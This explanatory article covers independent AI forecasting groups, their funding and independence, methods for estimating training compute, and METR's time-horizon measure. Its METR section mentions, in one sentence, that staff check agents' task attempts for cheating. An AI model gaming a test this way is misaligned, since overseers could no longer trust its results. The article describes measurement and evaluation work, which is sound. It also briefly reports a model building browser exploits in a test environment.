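# How independent AI forecasting groups earn trust and how their accuracy is tested

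## Who produces independent data and forecasts on AI?

Independent AI forecasting groups are research organisations, separate from the AI companies, that collect data on artificial intelligence, test what AI models can do, and predict how fast the technology will develop. Most are small American nonprofits that started in 2022 or later. It is easy to confuse whether such a group depends on the companies it studies with whether it measures well or predicts accurately. A group that takes no industry money can still measure badly, and a forecast based on accurate measurements of this year's models can still be wrong about next year's.

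### The main groups

Epoch AI mainly collects data on AI. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, volunteers began compiling information on hundreds of machine-learning models in 2021, and they founded the nonprofit after the success of their 2022 paper on training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and it is a rough measure of the size of the training effort. Epoch AI also tracks chips and data centres and runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. It built one of the best-known benchmarks, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

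METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that split off from the Alignment Research Center in December 2023. It studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Its best-known output is the "time horizon", the length of tasks that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a nonprofit founded in 2022, according to Cause IQ's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies what makes some people better forecasters than others. When it launched, FRI was analysing a tournament in which over 200 domain experts and skilled forecasters debated threats to humanity. It now also runs a standing panel of experts on AI.

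The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that writes scenarios, most notably *AI 2027*, and maintains a quantitative model of AI timelines. According to the encyclopedia entry *AI Futures Project*, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in April 2024 and founded the nonprofit in 2025.

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. It operates within another nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. It is known for large surveys of machine-learning researchers, though Grace is now the only researcher on its staff list. AI Digest, which belongs to the charity Sage, is a website of explainers and demonstrations of what current models can do.

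Metaculus is a website where anyone can post predictions, which the site combines. Two physicists and a data scientist founded it in November 2015. In September 2022 it became a public benefit corporation, a company with public purposes written into its charter (Metaculus, 2022). By 2025 Metaculus counted about 1.9 million predictions on some 10,000 questions, roughly half of which had a known answer.

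### Why outsiders came to matter

AI developers used to publish some of what these groups now have to estimate. OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute in its 2020 paper on the model. In 2023 it withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute, and gave competition as one of its reasons. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named compute and training information as examples of what it withholds as commercially sensitive. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, justified the group's data work by arguing that, by default, most information about AI stays with a few people close to the technology, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and late view of it.

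The people who hold the information also have a financial interest in how it sounds. In November 2026, METR published its findings on the pace of progress inside Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that the company was preparing to go public that same month, in what could be the largest initial public offering ever.

AI companies' own data can make AI look less capable than independent groups' charts do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* put its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks at 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The writer Ramez Naam used company data of this sort in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the independent groups' charts overstate what AI does in real work. However, OpenAI chose the tasks, the measure of success and the date of publication, and outsiders cannot repeat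 the count.

### Five kinds of claim

These groups publish direct measurements, estimates of undisclosed quantities, fitted trends, probability forecasts and scenarios. These kinds of output can look similar on a chart, but they differ in what evidence would show them to be wrong and how long readers must wait for it.

A direct measurement records the result of a test. For example, Epoch AI's researchers had GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, try to break into the Firefox browser by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in an offline test environment, the model built working attacks on six recent versions at about $1,000 each. Another team could try to repeat this with the same model and browser versions, so an error might surface within weeks. The researchers could not do the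 same to Chrome, but they added that better prompting or a stronger model could change that, so the failure is weaker evidence than the success. Benchmark scores are also limited because benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, which Naam argues are tidier than most real work.

Independent groups often have to estimate quantities that cannot be checked against a known answer. For example, Epoch AI has used trade data to suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A prosecution, leak or customs audit might show that this figure is wrong, but there is no set date for any of these, and they may never happen. Estimates of a model's training compute are similarly hard to check because only the developer knows the true number. For now, readers can only check such estimates indirectly, by seeing whether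 different evidence gives roughly the same figure.

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found, according to Bogaart and colleagues, that the amount of AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly additions double about every nine months (12 × ln 2 / ln 2.5). This is a fitted trend, a line or curve drawn through many measurements or estimates, so better data on past quarters could overturn it at any time.

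A trend extrapolation is a forecast that a measured rate of change will continue. If quarterly additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach about six times their present level in two years. A few more quarters of data would begin to test that forecast. Earlier data from the same series show that extrapolation can mislead. Additions grew about sixfold in 2023, and extrapolating from that would have predicted a 36-fold rise over the following two years, whereas Epoch AI's later rate implies a rise of about sixfold.

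Analysts often give an estimate with a confidence interval, a range showing how far the estimate could vary because the data are limited. For example, METR estimated in its study of Anthropic that benchmark scores for the company's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The interval does not cover errors in the method itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises some possible errors that METR named. The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow. METR's overall judgement was that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic had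 earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to the unreleased models in its own data.

Probability forecasts usually take longer to test, and the results are less clear. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such work, also discusses a 2025 question to FRI's expert panel about whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. One quarter of the experts gave this a probability of 81%, and another quarter only 30%. The question will stay open until 2040 unless mathematicians accept a proof sooner. Neither outcome would prove either group wrong, because events with a 30% chance do happen.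 Unless a forecaster gives a probability of 0 or 1, their accuracy can be tested only across many questions they have answered. According to the review, experts cannot yet have such a record for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

A scenario is a story of how events might unfold, with dates and causes. Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true as a whole, so one missed detail is weak evidence against it. The quantities behind the story are easier to test. The human-resources association SHRM lists separate forecasts on compute, timelines and takeoff (how fast AI would speed up its own development) that were published the same day. Naam compares the task lengths that *AI 2027* implies with OpenAI's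 internal data for June to October 2026, and finds much slower growth in OpenAI's data. Some quantities can be checked within months, others only when the story ends. Some scenarios are not predictions. The AI Futures Project wrote a later one, *AI 2040: Plan A*, to illustrate its recommendation to US policymakers. Because nobody has followed that recommendation, events cannot refute it.

In practice, claims about AI progress build on one another. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, analysts fit a trend to the index, and forecasters extend the trend. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind the index, and this alone moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. That shift is small compared with the leading model's score of 174 (Claude Fable 5.2), but a larger error in the method would affect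 every forecast based on the index.

### What "independent" means

Independence is a matter of degree and depends on at least four things: who funds a group, what access it has and who sets the terms, where its staff worked before and where they go next, and who makes the final decision about what it publishes. A group can be much more independent of AI companies in some of these respects than in others.

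METR is funded by donations. It refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies and says it has never accepted funding from the companies themselves, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. Epoch AI sells research and consulting, and OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath from it. Groups that avoid industry funding rely on donors, some of whom support several of these groups. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on AI risk, has supported Sage's work on AI Digest and, through the grant *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*, the Metaculus website. AI Impacts also lists it as a supporter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a main funder of the AI Futures Project and has recommended grants to METR.

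Access to a company makes a group better informed, but the company can withdraw it. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or model architecture. It also reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Anthropic's own standard for an evaluator's independence includes holding no equity in the company under review. This addresses financial conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses its evaluator.

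Staff move both ways between AI companies and forecasting groups. Kokotajlo came from OpenAI, and in 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, left with three other employees to start Mechanize, a company that makes data for automating work. People also move among the groups. Kokotajlo and Tegan McCaslin both contributed to AI Impacts, and McCaslin later joined FRI's founding team. Lifland, a lead author at the AI Futures Project, co-founded Sage. Christiano co-founded AI Impacts and also founded the centre that METR split off from. Because of these ties, agreement between two of these groups is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be, though the ties are not evidence that any group's numbers are biased.

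Editorial control, the power to alter or stop publication, can be partial, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that this had happened. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot," in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that outsiders would find METR's work harder to check.

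METR still reached its own verdicts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been more critical of an earlier risk report, writing that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic did not dictate these findings, but they still have to take much of the evidence on trust. Epoch AI hesitated over a similar arrangement in 2025. Sevilla wrote that testing models before release would improve Epoch's skills, but that non-disclosure agreements might prevent it from sharing what it learned.

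## How is undisclosed training compute estimated?

When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, outsiders can estimate it with two standard methods. One uses the model's size and training data, and the other uses the chips and how long they ran. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used both methods at OpenAI in 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*. Epoch AI now applies them across a free database of more than 3,700 models.

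### Counting from model size and data

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change then takes about twice as much computation again. That makes about six operations per parameter for every token:

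training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer runs through the same data several times, each pass counts.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a useful example because Meta published the inputs for both methods. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and its main training run used 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

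6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's published figure is also 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta may have used the same formula, so the match is weaker evidence for the method than it looks.

The formula leaves out the computation a language model uses to compare the tokens in a passage with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of the database's documentation that covers these methods, includes a more detailed formula with a term for these comparisons. For Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on passages of 8,192 tokens, that term adds about 8% to the estimate, or roughly half as much if the software skips comparisons with later tokens.

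Errors can be much larger for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula should include only those active parameters. If a model had 400 billion parameters but used 40 billion for each token, counting all of them would make the estimate ten times too high.

### Counting from chips and time

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model itself:

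training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range. Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend much of a large training run waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The total came to 30.84 million chip-hours, according to Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a technical summary that covers the whole model family. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format in which Meta reported its utilisation (*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) gives this peak speed). Running at that speed for 30.84 million hours, the chips would have performed about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The estimate then depends on the assumed utilisation:

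| Assumed utilisation | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Difference from Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 13% lower |
| 35% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about the same |
| 38% (lowest Meta reported) | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 10% higher |
| 43% (highest Meta reported) | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 24% higher |
| 50% | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 44% higher |

Meta reported utilisation of 38–43%, but its compute figure and chip-hours imply about 35%. The chip-hours may include time lost to breakdowns (Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone) or work outside the main training run. Meta may also have counted the computation used to compare tokens when it measured utilisation. The gap is at most a quarter, which is small for this kind of estimate.

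The number format also matters, because chips run faster with less precise numbers. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model on one chip for a week but did not give the number format. Epoch AI thinks the missing format could change the compute estimate fourfold. For OpenAI's Image GPT, Epoch knew only that training took about 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's older V100. It guessed a 16-bit format from the developer and the date, assumed 30% utilisation, and got an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

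Because of these guesses, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from model size and data when it can. Its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* compares the two methods on a few models for which both were possible, and the results differ by a factor of 1.7 at most. This agreement supports the formulas, but we can infer little from it about models whose developers publish neither set of inputs.

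### When developers publish neither

For many commercial models, researchers have to use weaker clues, such as training cost. Epoch AI estimated the compute behind Mistral Large, a French model, by dividing its known training cost by a cloud company's price for chip time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's comments suggested only that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Because that phrase is vague, Epoch AI's estimate covers a ninefold range, from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

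Sometimes one estimate depends on another. The developer Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴. But Inflection had already reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ for its previous, weaker model, so Epoch AI assumed that the new one had used at least that much. If so, the 40% figure implies that GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate. This would help confirm the estimate if Inflection had inside knowledge of GPT-4, but Inflection may also have been relying on an outside estimate.

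Benchmark scores are another clue, since models with more training compute tend to score higher. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of models with known training compute on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the score of the model in question, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results across benchmarks.

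This method assumes that a model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models behind the curve. Better algorithms and data can let a newer model reach the same score with less compute, in which case the method overestimates its compute. Epoch AI tried to limit the problem by using only comparison models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It gave no benchmark-based estimate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models and whose compute the method would probably have overestimated. It also excluded "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do extra computation while answering and their scores therefore don't depend only on their training.

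Epoch AI tested the method on models whose training compute was known, hiding that figure and estimating it from the models' scores. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate was close for Alibaba's Qwen-2, 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2, and about a third too low for the largest Llama 3 model, at 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Errors of this size make the estimates unreliable for close comparisons. Epoch AI's benchmark-derived estimates are 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, but that difference is too small to show that GPT-4o used more. The real errors could also be larger than in the test, because the test could only use models whose developers had been open about them, and secretive developers may train their models differently. The test also provides little evidence about models that used more than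 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, since none of the models listed in it did.

Using estimates made this way to study how benchmark scores depend on compute would also be partly circular, because the estimates come from curves relating the two. Epoch AI therefore marks them in the database and advises leaving them out of such studies.

### Error margins in the database

Each entry in the database has one of three confidence labels. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, each label has represented a 90% confidence interval since June 2024, so about nine in ten true values should fall within their intervals. The last column below shows the interval each label would give for a recorded value of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

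| Label | Stated error factor | Range for an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 10 | 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 31 | 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ |

(Epoch AI rounds the last factor to 30 on the database's main page.)

"Confident" covers figures that developers report directly and hardware estimates in which only the utilisation is a guess. "Likely" covers estimates such as MedBERT's, where the number format is unknown. "Speculative" mostly applies when researchers had to guess basic facts such as the hardware and the length of training.

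The intervals come from the researchers' judgement about what is missing. When the range is 31 times in either direction, its top is almost a thousand times its bottom. A single label covers compute, parameter count and dataset size, and it reflects whichever is most uncertain. A model can therefore be labelled "Speculative" even though its compute estimate is fairly good.

Uncertainty this large matters most for models near a threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also a threshold in EU law. It listed another 22 that it believed were below that level but could not confidently rule out.

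### GPT-4, Grok and GPT-5

Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute from secondhand reports about OpenAI's hardware and training time. In its documentation, Epoch AI uses this as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, which implies a range from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The bottom of that range is hard to believe because it is roughly the compute of Llama 3 8B (6 × 8 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens), a later and much weaker model. In its list of large models, Epoch AI labels the same estimate "low-precision" and reserves a separate "speculative" category for even vaguer cases. The "low-precision" label seems to fit the evidence better.

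Its estimate for Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 22 times the GPT-4 figure. Although Grok-3 is newer and larger than GPT-4, the list marks its estimate as "high-precision" because Musk and xAI had made public statements about the hardware and training. The certainty of an estimate depends on what the developer reveals, and in this case also on whether xAI's statements were accurate, so estimates have not simply become less certain with each generation of models.

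Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) ranks GPT-5 below GPT-4.5 but gives no figure for GPT-5's compute. It explains the ranking by a change in how OpenAI trained its models. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, which then improves particular skills. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get much more out of post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this could cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance by a factor of ten. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, and testing the new techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken longer. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably applied the techniques to a smaller model.

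This account is plausible, but it depends on a reading of OpenAI's priorities as well as on technical data. Even GPT-4.5's compute is uncertain. Epoch AI lists that model at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the GPT-5 article uses about $200 million as an illustrative pre-training cost. The article also puts Grok 4's training cost at around $500 million, and Epoch AI estimates that model's compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a dollar bought the same amount of compute for both models, GPT-4.5 used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the listed figure. The costs are rough, but a threefold error would be unsurprising for a "low-precision" estimate.

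The growth of post-training also makes it harder to say what should count as training compute. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training text for GPT-5, should the total include the larger model's compute? Epoch AI raises this kind of case without settling it. Its figures cover the final training run but not experiments. By that definition, GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, but developing it likely took more in total, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

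The simple formula also becomes less useful as post-training takes a larger share of compute. When that share was 1%, an estimate from the pre-training data alone was almost complete. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and an estimate based only on pre-training tokens would miss half the total.

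The article also predicts that GPT-6 will probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Unless OpenAI publishes the numbers, readers can check this forecast only against another estimate.

### How fast training compute is growing

If training compute grows by the same factor every year, the data points form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The slope of a line through the points gives the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. That interval is fairly narrow for one year but widens quickly over several. After three years, compute would be 64 times higher with fourfold annual growth and 216 times higher with sixfold growth.

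A growth rate can be more reliable than the estimates behind it. Random errors partly cancel out over many models, and an error that doubled every estimate would leave the growth rate unchanged. An error that grows over time is more serious because it distorts the growth rate. If the estimates were right five years ago but are now three times too high, a measured growth rate of 5x a year would correspond to a true rate of about 4x. Benchmark-derived estimates could drift in this way if researchers did not keep adjusting for better algorithms.

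The growth rate also depends on which models the analysts include. For a study of the hardware and training time behind the growth, Epoch AI left out fine-tuned models (existing models given some extra training) and models from before 2018, then kept only those among the ten largest by compute at release. Elsewhere, Epoch AI defines "frontier" models as the top five. Rules like these select the largest training runs, so the resulting trend is weak evidence about the typical model or even the most capable one.

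Estimated growth in training compute can depend heavily on which model is compared with GPT-4, as two models from February 2025 show. On the estimates in Epoch AI's list, compute grew about 5.0-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok-3, but only 1.8-fold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 over the same 23 months. Even if GPT-4.5 actually used three times its estimated compute, the rate rises only to about 3.1-fold a year. In September 2025, Epoch AI pointed out that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute, which over two and a half years is growth of less than 1.6-fold a year.

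The 5x trend is therefore a reasonable summary of the largest known training runs, but not a reliable way to estimate the compute of whichever model currently performs best. The trend may also omit some of the largest runs, because Epoch AI gives no compute figure for o3, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Data centres and spending

Researchers can check how much training compute a developer could have used by looking at its data centres, which are hard to hide. Epoch AI keeps a separate database of them. Satellite images can show a site's buildings and cooling equipment, and permits may state how much electricity it can use. Researchers can convert that power into a number of chips because the power each type of chip draws is public.

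The formula Epoch AI uses to estimate a training run's power draw can also be used to estimate compute from a site's power capacity. An H100 draws 700 watts. Counting the rest of the server multiplies this by about 1.82, and counting cooling and other building needs multiplies it by a further 1.08 or so at an efficient modern site. Each chip therefore needs almost 1,400 watts, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 73,000 of them. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, they would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3.

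This method is better for setting an upper limit on a model's training compute than for estimating it, because the owner might split the site between several projects or use much of it to serve customers. The result also depends on the type of chip, which analysts can't identify from a photograph of the roof, and newer chips usually do more work per watt. If a developer trains one model across several sites, the limit for a single site will be too low.

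Epoch AI has recently published more data on companies' total computing resources. In September 2026 it introduced a tool with data on compute use at five leading AI companies, according to its *Leading AI companies*. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. It estimated that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These rates are not directly comparable with the 5x trend in training compute, because the spending also covers experiments and running models for customers, and because the amount of computation a dollar buys changes over time.

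### Checking estimates against later disclosures

The most direct way to test an estimate is to compare it with a figure the developer discloses later. Epoch AI's test with hidden compute values is a partial substitute, but the researchers already had the answers when they designed it. A systematic comparison would need a copy of the database from before each disclosure, because Epoch AI can revise an entry when new information appears. Llama 4 Behemoth is a better candidate for this comparison than Llama 3.1 405B, because Epoch AI published a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP while Meta was still training it. Meta published the compute for Llama 3.1 405B on the day it released the model.

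The estimate and the disclosure would also have to measure the same thing. Some developers count a multiplication and an addition as one operation, which halves the total, whereas Epoch AI counts them as two. Epoch AI includes pre-training in its main figure but records fine-tuning separately. If a developer calculated its disclosed figure by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, a match would confirm only that outsiders had the right inputs. A figure based on chip-hours and measured utilisation would be a more independent check.

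With enough disclosures, researchers could also test the confidence labels. For 20 estimates labeled "Speculative", about 18 of the true values should fall within a factor of 31 of the estimate. If all 20 fell within a factor of three, the label would be far too cautious. The sample might still be unrepresentative, because companies may be more willing to disclose compute for old models or models that make them look efficient.

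Epoch AI has asked developers for the data that such a test would need. *Please Report Your Compute* summarises an opinion piece in which Epoch AI researchers called on developers to report their compute consistently. They argued that this would show how much of AI's progress comes from scale and how much from better algorithms, and would help with forecasting and regulation.

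## How does METR measure AI time horizons, and how firm are the numbers?

METR measures the ability of AI agents by their 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because benchmark scores gave little idea of what models could do in practice. In its 2025 announcement of the paper, METR reported that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model will complete it. It suggested that agents have more trouble linking many steps together than with any single step.

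A two-hour horizon is a measure of how hard a task is, not of how long a model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From tasks to a horizon

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks grouped by similarity into about 80 families. Sixty-six are very short software tasks. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. The shortest tasks in the suite take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

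To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours (√(2 × 8)), while the ordinary average is five. When METR has no successful timed attempt, a researcher usually estimates the length instead, sometimes with an expert's help. This is common for long tasks, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more.

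The model then attempts each task, usually six or eight times, using software that gives it tools and relays the results of its actions. METR's staff check suspicious attempts for cheating, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

METR summarises the results with an S-shaped curve for each model. The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

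Here *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. METR's software searches for the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Because similar tasks provide overlapping evidence, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Sixteen tasks in one family therefore count as much as four unrelated tasks.

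The same curve gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, METR's 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. A slope of 0.6 comes close to METR's curve for the model, and gives an 80% horizon of:

719 × (1/0.8 − 1)^(1/0.6) = 719 × 0.25^1.67 ≈ 71 minutes

So a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a horizon of little more than an hour at 80%. If the slope were 1, its 80% horizon would be three hours.

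The 80% figure is also less independent of the 50% figure than it looks. One slope has to describe success on both easy and hard tasks, so a model that improves only on hard tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors pointed this out in a METR note on the measure's limitations. Some work is worth automating only at around 99% reliability, but he estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with fewer than 1% of the tasks containing errors.

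The 50% chance of success at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, it first reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. On Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes and the interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours.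 Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but a 10% lead over the previous best model still means little.

### Why there are several doubling times

METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log₂(horizon) = a + (release date in days) / D

*D* is the doubling time, the number of days in which the horizon doubles. METR's answer depends on the starting year and the set of tasks:

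| Models included | Original tasks (2025) | Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old results for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, and 89 days means about 17 times.

The starting year matters partly because progress was uneven. On Time Horizon 1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version 3.6 minutes. A trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out this flat stretch, so it describes recent progress better than one that starts in 2023, but it uses fewer models. METR gave a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 but none for the doubling time since 2024.

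The new task suite also made the trend steeper, because it lowered the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, which makes the rate of growth about a quarter higher, though METR describes progress as 20% more rapid. METR had no strict rule for selecting tasks, and it thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Some of the movement was also chance. When METR reran five models on the original tasks with different testing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78.

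Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. About five more doublings would bring the leading model to one working month, or 167 hours. That would happen in mid-2028 if the horizon doubles every 196 days, or in early 2027 if it doubles every 89 days.

Growth may also not stay exponential. METR compared several curves using models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a finite date. METR rejected a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because the data showed no slowdown. It also noted that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data could produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a reason not to draw a ceiling on the chart, as some critics want, but a ceiling may still exist.

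The faster growth since 2024 is hard to interpret for the same reason. It could be the start of continuous acceleration or a single move to a faster rate. According to the METR note, there is a good argument for eventual acceleration, because an AI that could match people on any task would have an infinite horizon, but there is little data on how quickly it would happen. The note adds that in one forecasting model, different assumptions about the acceleration move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

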